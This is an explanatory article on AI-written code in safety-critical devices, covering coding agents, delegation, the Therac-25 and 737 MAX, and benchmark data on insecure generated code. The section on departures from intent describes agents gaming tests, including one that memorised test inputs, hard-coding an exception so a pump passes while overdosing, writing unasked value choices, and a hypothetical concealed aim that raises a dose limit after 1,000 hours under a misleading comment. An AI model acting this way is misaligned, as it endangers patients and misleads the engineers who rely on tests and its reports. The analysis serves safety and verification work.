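# AI-Generated Code in Safety-Critical Systems: Departures from Human Intent, Verification and Accountability

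## Safety-critical software and how language models came to write it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, cut off an essential service or cause major financial loss. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) lists aerospace, cars, medical devices, railways and nuclear energy as the usual examples, and power grids and payment networks also meet the definition. These systems rely more and more on software, and until a few years ago people wrote nearly all of it, by hand or with tools that followed fixed rules. Language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting how a given text will continue, now write a growing share of it. Generated code is code that a language model wrote, whether or not a person edited it before use.

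Using generated code in a ventilator or a substation raises three questions. How can the code depart from what the people responsible for the system wanted? Which checks can detect the departure before it does harm? If no check detects it, who is accountable for the result?

### How software comes to hurt someone

Software can injure people only through the equipment it controls or the decisions it informs, so safety engineers examine the whole system's state rather than the code alone. They call a state that can lead to harm a hazard.

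Suppose an infusion pump delivers a painkiller into a vein, and the code behind its stop button saves a record of the event to memory before cutting the motor. The order of those two steps is the defect. While the memory has room, saving takes a few milliseconds and nobody notices. Months later the memory fills up, the save never finishes, and the pump keeps running after the button is pressed. This is a hazard, but it leads to an accident only if a patient is connected, the drug is strong enough to suppress breathing, and no nurse is close enough to clamp the tube. If the bag held salt water, or the motor had a separate hardware cut-off, the same defect would lead to the same hazardous state, but the only consequence would be a repair.

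The number of defects is therefore a poor measure of danger, because a hundred mistakes in the pump's help screens may matter less than those two steps in the wrong order.

Code can also create a hazard without containing a mistake in the usual programming sense. A specification states in writing what the software must do, while intent covers everything the responsible people want, including what they never wrote down. If the pump's specification had said "record every stop command before acting on it", because somebody wanted a complete log, the code above would have met its specification exactly and the patient would have been no safer. The standards that govern this kind of software rank it by how much harm its failure could do and, according to Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), demand traceable evidence that the program satisfies its safety requirements. If those requirements are wrong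 or incomplete, such evidence does not show that the program is safe.

### From a request to a program

The idea of a machine that writes programs is older than language models. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, a bachelor's thesis that reviews the field, begin with researchers who in 1969 treated programming as a kind of theorem proving. The user of such a system writes the specification as a logical formula:

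∀x ∃z R(x, z)

The formula means that every input x has an output z that satisfies the required relation R. For a sorting program, R requires z to contain the same items as x, in sorted order. The system then looks for a proof that such a z always exists, and the steps of the proof become the program. Induction in the proof becomes recursion in the program, and case distinctions become branches. The resulting code satisfies R by construction, but somebody has to state R completely and exactly, which Arnania and colleagues consider often as hard as writing the program.

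A language model needs no R. The user describes the task in ordinary language and may add existing code. Software splits this text into tokens, which are short pieces of words or symbols, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a marker for the end. For a request q and a program made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of getting exactly that program is

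P(t₁, …, tₙ | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

No term in this product represents correctness. Developers train the model on vast amounts of text and source code, and later often on feedback about whether its programs ran and passed tests. This makes working code probable, so the output is often good. But unlike a requirement in R, which rules programs out, a requirement in the request only shifts the probabilities. In 2025 Umer asked five free chatbots for code that was "100% compliant" with MISRA C++, a rule book for using C++ in critical systems, and none produced fully compliant code. Newer models have since replaced those five, but they produce code by the same procedure.

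### The coding agent

Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, a coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats this with little human input. In OpenAI's account of its own agent, Codex, the software around the model, called the harness, puts the user's instructions into a prompt and queries the model. If the response includes a tool call, such as a command to open a file or run the tests, the harness executes it, appends the result to the text and queries the model again. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the agent fixes a bug in a login module. It reads several files, runs the existing tests to see what fails, edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes a problem flagged by a style checker, tests once more and saves the change.

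Every turn ends with a message to the user, such as one saying that the agent has added the requested file. OpenAI treats this message as the signal that the loop has ended. Evidence that the code is correct has to come from the tests, not the message, and it depends on what the tests covered. An agent that wrote the pump's stop routine and tested it only on a simulated pump with an empty memory would see every test pass, even if the routine failed when the memory held data.

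Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent, sometimes more than a hundred. These figures come from a model's reading of the transcripts. They exclude sessions that ran without a person in the conversation, so they probably understate how much work people hand over.

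The split between planning and execution matters for safety because decisions of either kind can create hazards. Requiring the pump to stop when the nurse presses the button is a planning decision. Whether the program saves the log entry before or after it cuts the motor seems like an execution detail, which the person typically leaves to the agent, but saving the entry first could delay the stop. Users with more expertise also delegated more per instruction. A prompt from someone the classifier rated an expert at the task led to about twelve actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice.

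### Degrees of delegation

Autocompletion is the lightest form. The model proposes the rest of a line or function, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing, looking at the code the whole time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved beyond autocompletion. Between 2023 and 2025, they asked chatbots for short snippets and copied them into an editor. Coding agents then began to write and edit entire files, and by 2026 agents ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents.

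Many companies now work with the reviewed change, in which an agent prepares a complete modification and a person reads and approves it before it is merged into the shared codebase. Approval does not guarantee that the person read the change closely. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) relays Google's account that its engineers, who used to prompt for completions, now supervise autonomous teams of agents. Anthropic admits that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

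Vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined, is further along the scale. The developer describes what the program should do, accepts the generated source with minimal review and judges it by running it. Wei and colleagues think this may be adequate for low-criticality consumer software, but they see no path to certification for a safety-critical system built this way. At the end of the scale, code goes into service without anyone having read it.

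The finished code does not show where on this scale it was produced. The pump's stop routine could be the same twenty lines in every case, but the cases differ in whether anyone who understood pumps had a chance to notice the order of the steps. That person may not be able to read code. In the Claude Code sessions that produced code, people outside the software professions reached a verified success 29 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for software professionals. A clinical engineer can now get a working program from an agent without being able to review it.

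### Generated code is not AI inside the product

Code generated by a language model is ordinary program text, which engineers can read, test, compare with earlier versions and freeze. Once frozen, it runs without the model that wrote it. A pump can therefore contain generated code without containing any AI, and every established method for checking software applies to it. A medical scanner, by contrast, may contain a neural network that classifies images. The network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical weights, and engineers cannot trace a mistake, such as classifying a shadow as a tumour, to a particular line of code.

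The distinction between writing software and operating it is less clear when an agent runs commands on a live system. Freezing the code does not protect the system from those commands. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions that Anthropic classed as operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent.

Generated code is only text, but it differs from earlier code partly because a language model writes it. A programmer who is unsure whether the system should wait for the log before stopping can ask the hardware engineer. A model can ask too, but the procedure doesn't require it to, and it may instead fill the gap with the most probable continuation.

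The volume of code has also grown. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this ratio almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, developers and their agents saved roughly one billion changes in 2025; by mid-2026, according to Anthropic, the rate was 275 million a week. Google reports smaller gains. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* cites a claim that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search shipped 35 percent more code with a recent model.

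The third novelty, and for safety work perhaps the most awkward, is the missing record of why the code is the way it is. A human author leaves design notes, or can at least try to remember. An agent leaves a transcript if somebody keeps it, and any reason it gives for a line is itself generated text, which may or may not match what produced the line. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026), a study with ten senior experts at four companies, names traceability, along with determinism and reliability, among the strict demands that make generative tools hard to adopt in this field. (Embedded software is the software built into a device.)

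Sometimes a manufacturer does not know that a language model helped write its code. Black Duck, a vendor of software-security tools, surveyed more than 750 developers for a 2025 report on embedded software. A quarter of the organisations prohibited AI coding assistants, and three quarters of those, or nearly one in five of all the organisations, admitted that their developers used them anyway.

### How much code models write

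The highest figures come from companies that build the models. On 22 April, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* that 75 percent of all new code at Google was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* puts the share in October 2024 at 25 percent. Pichai does not say whether the 75 percent is a share of lines, characters or changes.

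Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The company calls it conservative because the attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include files that other tools generated automatically. Its leaders' public estimate of 90 percent or more also includes scripts and experimental code.

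Neither company is typical, and both sell coding models. Fortune (2026) cites an outside measurement, a study published in *Science* in January 2026 that classed about 29 percent of Python functions from the United States on GitHub as AI-written, with lower shares in other countries. The study covers only one programming language on one platform. The *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) from Sonar, which sells tools that check code, asked developers for their own estimate and got 42 percent, but that figure includes code that a model only assisted with. In the same survey, 58 percent of developers reported using AI on mission-critical services.

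The evidence for devices is thinner. RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software, surveyed more than 200 professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. Design & Development Today's *Report Details AI and Security Gaps for Embedded Software* reports that 80.5 percent of them used AI tools in 2025 and 83.5 percent had deployed AI-generated code to production. The second figure can be higher only if some respondents had shipped such code without currently using the tools, or answered for their teams. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* adds that about half called their use of AI moderate and more than a quarter called it extensive.

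These percentages count respondents, so an engineer whose team shipped one generated function counts as much as one whose team shipped a whole generated controller. They make it credible that generated code already runs in medical and industrial equipment, but they don't measure how much of the code there is generated or where in the device it runs. A pump maker that used a model only for the settings menu would count the same as one that used it for the stop button.

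## Five ways generated code can depart from what people intended

When generated code goes wrong in a pump, the remedy depends on how it went wrong. A team that treats every departure as a bug will write more tests, which help with only some departures. The first step in telling departures apart is to distinguish four things that people often confuse when they say a program works.

### Intent, specification, tests and code

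Suppose an infusion pump delivers a painkiller and must never give more than 10 units in any hour. The intent is to relieve pain without stopping the patient's breathing. The specification is the written rule that sets the 10-unit limit. The tests are a few simulated requests, each paired with the dose the pump should deliver. The code is the software that controls the pump on the ward.

Intent, specification, tests and code form six pairs, and a mismatch can occur in any of them. The specification does not match the intent if 10 units is dangerous for some patients. The tests do not fully cover the specification if none of them runs from one hour into the next. Tests can also conflict with the intent, because an agent that writes its own tests may record whatever the code does today as the expected answer, which turns a mistake into a requirement. The code can violate the specification or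 fail a test. Finally, the code can do something that no responsible person would want in a situation that neither the specification nor the tests mention, such as a broken sensor.

The gap between tests and code is the only one that shows up without anyone looking for it, because a test fails. A coding agent that edits until the tests pass can close that gap completely and leave the other five unchanged.

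### Error, and the Therac-25

An error is a departure that serves nobody's purpose. In the pump, the code counts the units delivered, refuses any request that would take the count past 10, and resets the count to zero on the clock hour. A patient who gets 10 units at 9:59 can get 10 more at 10:01, which makes 20 in two minutes. If D(a, b) stands for the units delivered between times a and b, the specification requires

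D(t − 60 min, t) ≤ 10 for every time t

but the code enforces only

D(h, t) ≤ 10, where h is the last full hour before t.

Any sixty-minute period overlaps at most two clock hours, so the code allows up to 20 units in that time. In ordinary English, "per hour" can describe either formula. The clock version is easier to write, and on most days the two pumps would behave alike.

People made errors of this kind long before language models did. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs two of the cases, both at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed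 return through the remaining fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she switched it on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one ordered. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. The prescription was for 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the overdose. A second patient died in May, three weeks after the same operator had made and corrected the same typing error.

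The program ran several tasks at once, which communicated through shared variables. One task handled the keyboard and set a flag when the operator seemed to have finished. A second task waited for the flag, then read the chosen mode and set the beam's operating parameters for it. A third moved the turntable into position, using a different part of the same variable. If the operator changed the mode after the first task had set the flag, the turntable followed the correction but the beam parameters did not, and the software seems to have had no check that the two agreed. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds, so a slow typist would never see the fault. After the first accident, the manufacturer's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out that the speed of editing triggered it.

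This was simply an error, since no requirement called for it and nobody gained by it. But the bug alone does not explain the deaths. The older Therac-20 had the same bug, which only blew fuses because independent hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. The maker of the Therac-25 relied largely on software for that protection. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. If a model writes both the pump's dose limit and the routine that should cut the motor when the limit fails, one misreading of "any hour" can disable both.

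### Wrong specification, and the 737 MAX

In 1993, Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors at all. They judged that most computer-related accidents came from requirements that left something out or didn't provide for some condition. They were writing about human programmers, but a model that faithfully follows flawed requirements will reproduce those flaws in its code.

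Suppose the pump's code now handles the rolling hour correctly, but the people who chose the 10-unit limit had adults in mind, and a ward uses the pump for a 15-kilogram child. If the safe dose rose in proportion to weight, a limit that suited a 70-kilogram adult would be more than four times what is safe for the child. The code would still pass every test, and a mathematical proof that it meets its specification would also succeed.

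Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-documented case of something similar in aviation. Its larger engines tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how MCAS worked when first delivered. The system activated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a single sensor reported an angle of attack above a threshold. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

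On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. In one six-minute period MCAS issued more than 20 automatic commands, and the crew countered them until the last few, which they did not fully offset. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019 a false reading from one sensor again activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which then crashed, killing 157 people.

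This sequence could occur without a coding error. The repairs also suggest that the fault was in the control laws, which are the rules that the software implements. The American regulator, the FAA (2020), describes in its review of the aircraft how Boeing changed these rules, whereas fixing a bug would have meant changing the code to match them. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose.

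Indonesian investigators found that the assumptions about how crews would respond to a malfunction were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong (quoted in AIN, 2019). They also found that the reliance on one sensor had met all certification requirements, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*. The NTSB explains that when Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement. The test pilots therefore faced none of the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off, such as conflicting airspeed readings and a shaking control column.

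The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* quotes two of Boeing's own requirements for MCAS, that it must have no objectionable interaction with the piloting and that it must not interfere with recovery from a dive. MCAS violated both requirements in each accident. Yet in 2016, after a test pilot had struggled with repeated activation, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA inside the company questioned the behaviour, and Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". The conclusion and the later violations are probably compatible because a specification has levels. The software followed the detailed rules about thresholds and timing, but when a sensor reading was false, following those rules violated the more general requirements. An engineer who gives a model only the detailed rules could get the same result.

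Requirements also become outdated. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, notes that Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns and then modified it for low speeds. According to the review's covering letter, complying with every rule does not ensure safety when the rules do not cover every scenario.

### Test gaming, unrequested value choices and concealed aims

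Test gaming is a form of reward hacking in which code scores well on tests without doing the job those tests are meant to check. Suppose the pump's tests request 4, 8 and 12 units within an hour and expect it to deliver 4, 8 and 10. The agent writes code that delivers whatever the nurse requests, except that a request for exactly 12 yields 10. All three tests pass, but a request for 15 delivers 15. Unlike the clock-hour mistake, this special case makes sense only to someone who has read the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a cruder real example, in which an agent "built" a compiler as a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

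A model makes an unrequested value choice when its code settles a conflict between things people care about in a way they didn't ask for. For example, the specification doesn't cover what the pump should do if its drug flow sensor fails. The code could stop the pump and sound an alarm, or it could keep delivering at the last known rate. Nurses who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them, so the model writes code that keeps delivering without an alarm. But without the sensor, the pump can't check whether it is keeping to 10 units.

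Continuing can be the right choice. If the bag held a drug that kept up the patient's blood pressure, stopping suddenly could be more dangerous. But a clinical team should have weighed the risk of overdose against the risks of interruption and alarm fatigue, and nobody on the team knew there was a decision to make. A human programmer working alone could have made the same choice, but one model may repeat it in code for many manufacturers.

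The most serious departure is a concealed contrary aim, where the code serves an end that the responsible people would reject and keeps them from noticing. Suppose the pump enforces its 10-unit limit correctly for its first 1,000 hours of service, then raises the limit to 40. No test simulates 1,000 hours, and a comment beside the line that raises the limit describes it as a calibration allowance. The aim could be that of an attacker who tampered with the model's training data, or one the model itself had developed. The definition covers both cases, however often each occurs.

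### Telling the departures apart

A patient who receives 20 units is in the same danger whatever the cause, but identifying the type of departure helps an engineer decide where to look for others. After a clock-hour error, the other timing code is worth rechecking. A memorised test puts every test result from that agent in doubt, and a concealed aim puts everything else the agent wrote in doubt too.

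Three questions help. Does the problem shrink as models become more able? Does it depend on being checked, so that the code would have come out differently had the tests been different? Does the model's own account of the code match the code? The definitions suggest these answers, which are expectations rather than measurements:

| Departure | Shrinks with ability? | Depends on being checked? | Account matches code? |
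|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Usually | No | Often not, through the same misunderstanding |
| Wrong specification | Only if the model questions the request | No | Yes |
| Test gaming | In part | Yes | Sometimes, if the model admits it |
| Unrequested value choice | No clear reason to | No | Often leaves the choice out |
| Concealed contrary aim | No; ability may help to hide it | Yes | No |

None of the questions is decisive alone. A model that misread "any hour" will describe its clock-hour counter as an hourly limit without intending to deceive, so a mismatch between account and code is a reason to read the code closely but does not prove concealment. A model's ability is equally ambiguous evidence. Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests of single features, held back other tests that combined the features, and counted any shortfall on the held-out tests as reward hacking. The shortfall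 was smaller for more capable models but never disappeared. This measure counts the memorised compiler, but it also counts programs whose features worked separately and failed together, which a careful programmer could write without meaning to cheat.

A fault that disappears under testing can also wrongly suggest a concealed aim. The Therac-25 malfunctioned during treatment but not when the maker's engineers tested for the problem. The difference is how the condition got into the program. No line of the Therac-25's code mentioned fast typing; the fault arose from the timing of tasks that shared a variable. The pump that counts to 1,000 hours and then raises its limit needs an explicit instruction to do so, and an engineer can ask what else that instruction could be for.

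A branch in the pump's code that raises the limit to 40 might be an override for intensive care that the manufacturer requested. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on the security of AI agents, that the content of an action cannot show whether it is legitimate, and that one must know who authorised it and for what task. One of them took 45 attack tasks from two benchmarks and constructed for each a plausible situation in which a legitimate user would ask for the same action. An inventive person can do that for almost anything, so the exercise shows that the ambiguity can arise, but not that it is common. A reviewer who has only the pump's code, without the requests that led to it, may therefore be unable to tell a feature from sabotage.

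The category of other cases depends on how the code came to be written. Suppose the agent first wrote a correct rolling hour, found it awkward, and switched to the clock-hour counter because the tests passed either way. The final code is identical to the honest mistake, but this is closer to test gaming, and only the transcript would reveal it. The Therac-25 also had a borderline feature. Operators did not have to re-enter a prescription after a slip, which Leveson and Turner regard as making the machine easier to use but less safe. This was a value choice if a programmer added it unasked, but part of the specification if hospitals had asked for it.

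Drift is a change over time in what a model favours. It is not a sixth kind of departure, because the five kinds describe what ends up in the code. An agent might begin a long session treating the 10-unit limit as absolute, receive thirty requests to cut down on alarms, and by evening write the sensor routine that keeps delivering without sounding an alarm. The result is an unrequested value choice caused by drift. Under pressure to finish, the same agent might also drift into gaming its tests. Siu and colleagues group task drift with agents that pursue their own goals, because in both cases nobody authorised the objective the agent ends up with.

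### Can code be misaligned?

Some of these departures are called "misaligned", but there is a serious objection to applying that word to code. Misalignment is a tendency to pursue something other than what developers or users intend, and code doesn't pursue anything. The instruction that keeps the pump running after a sensor failure has no goal, and the model that wrote it may no longer exist once the code is frozen. On this view, "misaligned code" is a category mistake. The phrase may also do harm by shifting attention from the people who chose the tools and signed the release to a supposed will in the machine. Leveson and Turner made a related complaint about earlier accounts of the Therac-25, which blamed only a software error.

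Code has no aims, as the objection says, but an object can carry out an aim without having one. A shopkeeper who files down his brass weights cheats every customer, even when he is not in the shop. A full description of what is wrong with the weights has to mention the cheating, because if they were merely inaccurate, one would expect some of them to be too heavy. The pump that relaxes its limit after 1,000 hours is similar. Calling the change a defect and stopping there leaves out that it occurs precisely where no test reaches.

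Code can set a priority that no person or model ever held as a view. If code must either stop or continue when a sensor fails, either choice ranks the risk of overdose against the risk of interruption. MCAS can be read in the same way. The software repeated its command five seconds after the pilots had countered it, which in effect ranked the sensor's reading above the pilots' response, even if nobody at Boeing believed in that ranking.

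A harder objection remains even if all this is accepted, because it is unclear whose aim the code carries out when no attacker is involved. The shopkeeper plainly has aims, but it is disputed whether a language model has any. The question can still be framed in terms of behaviour. Suppose a model wrote code for a hundred different pumps, and the limit failed only under conditions that the tests left out, in forms that varied with the tests. Treating the model as having an aim would then predict what it did with the next pump, while treating the failures as random slips would not. A single program seldom provides such evidence, which comes from seeing how many programs change with the checks. "Misaligned" is therefore a safer description of a model than of any one piece of code, and an investigator with only one faulty pump can usually establish what the code does long before establishing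 why.

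## How often generated code is defective or insecure

Plain error is the easiest of the five departures to count, since it requires only a program and a test that the program fails. Researchers have counted vulnerabilities, defects that an attacker can exploit, far more than any other kind of error. In an infusion pump, a vulnerability might let someone on the hospital network change the dose. But most of the programs researchers measured are web services and open-source projects, so the rates are only a rough estimate for medical or industrial devices.

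### Where the mistakes come from

A model trained to continue public code learns what programmers usually write, which is not always safe. Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools, reports in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) that models avoided SQL injection, where a user's text runs as a database command, in 83 percent of tests. They avoided log injection, where a user's text forges entries in the system's records, in only 12 percent. Both mistakes consist of trusting text from outside. A likely reason for the gap is that programmers have long had a standard safe way to query a database, while few clean text before logging it. Veracode's explanation, which also fits the figures, is that some weaknesses depend on how user input moves through the system, which a model can't learn as a fixed pattern.

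Existing code in a project also affects how secure an agent's new code is. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to rewrite it. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. When that code was less secure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. The agents included current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ignorance explains only part of the drop, because agents asked to review their own vulnerable code identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. In a second experiment, where agents built a new web application next to unrelated insecure ones, the drop was only 3.4 points. The first experiment more closely resembles a pump maker extending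 its old C code.

Models also invent the names of packages, the bundles of ready-made code that programs often load. Models generate package names by predicting text, so they may produce one that sounds right but does not exist. Anyone can publish packages in registries such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript), so an attacker can register an invented name and deliver malicious code to anyone who follows the suggestion. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) cites a study of 16 models from 2024 in which 5.2 percent of package references from commercial models, and 21.7 percent from open-source ones, were invented. Its own test of five frontier models from 2026 found rates between 3.63 and 5.02 percent. All five invented the same 104 names, so an attacker can predict which names to register. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had already hosted malware.

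Smaller models that run on a developer's own machine also invent packages. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave such models 300 prompts and got code free of invented packages in 76 percent of runs. Half the names they flagged did exist on PyPI, as poor lookalikes of well-known projects. Some of these, such as "pil", are names that programs use to load a genuine package published under another name, so it can be hard to tell an invention from a slip. An invented function is usually less dangerous than an invented package, at least in a language like C, because the program fails to build and somebody notices.

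Missing context leads to mistakes that are harder to notice. A pump motor's documentation may say that the motor takes 200 milliseconds to stop, but if it is not in the codebase, the model can only guess the stopping time. Models overlook context even when it is public. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, found that between 8 and 35 percent of runs, depending on the model, used a function the framework already provided. The models mostly wrote their own version, which usually worked but left the team with more code to maintain.

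Concurrency, where several tasks run at once and share data, is hard for a different reason. A correct program and a faulty one may differ by a single line, and the fault shows only when the tasks happen to interleave in a certain order. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in

C(20, 10) = 184,756

different orders, and a test run exercises one of them. The Therac-25's fault needed an operator who edited quickly. A model that developers trained partly on whether its programs passed tests has therefore had little feedback on faults like this, and the same goes for rare states such as a full memory or a broken sensor. Direct measurements are scarce. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, and lists edge cases, concurrency, outdated function calls and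 complex state changes as the weak spots. These match what one would expect from the training, but a survey of technology leaders cannot establish how common the faults are.

### How much working code is insecure

The most quoted figure is that 45 percent of generated code is vulnerable. It comes from the 2025 edition of Veracode's study, in which the company gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), which announced the latest edition in July, reports a failure rate of 44 percent. Nearly all the code compiled. The best of the 11 newly tested models, GPT-5.5, failed 32 percent of the security tests, and the worst, Qwen3.7-max, failed half. Models that reason at length before answering did somewhat better, but models specialised for coding did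 not.

The 44 percent figure comes from tasks that can each be completed by a secure or an insecure method. Most code involves no such choice, so the figure can't be applied to generated code in general. The tests cover four languages and four kinds of weakness, with pass rates from 12 to 87 percent, so a different mix of tasks would have given a different average. Veracode also tested the models on their own, without security instructions, whereas a developer's agent can run its code and look for problems.

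Academic benchmarks that attack the finished program are more informative. In *BaxBench*, Vero et al. (2025) asked models to write the server side of web applications, ran functional tests, and then tried real exploits. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced correct code for 62 percent of tasks, and exploits succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) reported a run on the benchmark's 28 scenarios in which 26 programs worked and 17 of those were also secure.

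In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They removed the code affected by 150 known vulnerabilities in real projects and asked agents to rewrite it at three scales: a function, a whole file, and a large part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security, and the agents never saw the tests. Six frontier agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1 percent. Agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, such as who may see which record. They again lacked the necessary context, and more turns did not make up for it.

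A third benchmark, SusVibes, comes from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which collected 186 features that human programmers had first written insecurely and later fixed, and asked agents to write them afresh. Endor Labs, a security vendor, has since run newer models on tasks from the same benchmark, which allows a comparison over time. One task involved an error log in Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The original code served the log through a route that bypassed the login. The page worked, but anyone on the network could read it. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was the only model to detect the bypass and put the log behind the login.

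The table combines the original result with the later scores in Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 45.2% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 56% |
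| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% | 58% |

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Unlike the original researchers, Endor Labs told its agents to follow good security practice. It also dropped a few tasks it considered unfairly strict. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* repeated one of the paper's runs and got a security score of 7.5 percent, compared with the 10.5 percent it listed for the paper, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The newer scores exclude solutions that a model had recalled from its training data or copied from elsewhere. Without that correction, Opus 5 would have scored 46.4 percent instead of 32.4 percent, which shows how much of a model's apparent skill can be memory of public code.

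Results vary widely between sets of tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code in 86.7 percent of attempts at 48 tasks, whereas the figure on Wu and colleagues' tasks was 25.1 percent. The choice of task seems to matter more than the choice of model. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities with large, scattered fixes in large projects. None of these numbers estimates how much of the code in a hospital or a power station is insecure. They do show that passing functional tests is weak evidence of security, and even passing security tests rules out only the attacks that those tests include.

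A general instruction to write secure code helped only slightly on the same 48 tasks. It raised the share of secure programs from 87.1 to 91.2 percent but cut the share of working ones from 94.2 to 88.8 percent, so the share that was both secure and working rose by about one point. Agents in the SusVibes study showed a similar loss of function when given hints about the weakness to avoid. That tradeoff may be acceptable on a website, but in a pump, an overcautious check that rejects a legitimate dose is a new hazard.

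### What the MISRA comparison can show

Umer's test of five free chatbots is one of the few that used a rule book for critical systems, the 2008 edition of MISRA C++. Each chatbot wrote a program of 52 to 69 lines to compute checksums, short numbers used to detect whether data changed in transit. Umer checked the programs with PC-lint Plus, a tool that analyzes code without running it. It reported 13 violations for DeepSeek, 18 for ChatGPT, 25 for Copilot, 32 for Gemini and 67 for Meta AI. DeepSeek's program was the only one that failed to build.

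The counts exaggerate some of the differences. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of example data, where the tool flagged the type of each number. According to Umer, only one violation of a mandatory rule was in ChatGPT's checksum routines themselves, and ChatGPT fixed it when he pointed it out.

In this test, an ordinary checking tool found violations that the request for full compliance had not prevented. Each model attempted one small task once, which is too little to rank the models or estimate a violation rate for critical software. The models also chose different checksum algorithms, which makes their results harder to compare. A checksum routine avoids most of what makes embedded software difficult, because it takes some bytes and returns a number without waiting for a sensor, sharing data with another task or keeping state between calls. Compliant code can also be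 incorrect, since the pump software that resets its dose counter on the clock hour could satisfy every MISRA rule.

### Changing code over months

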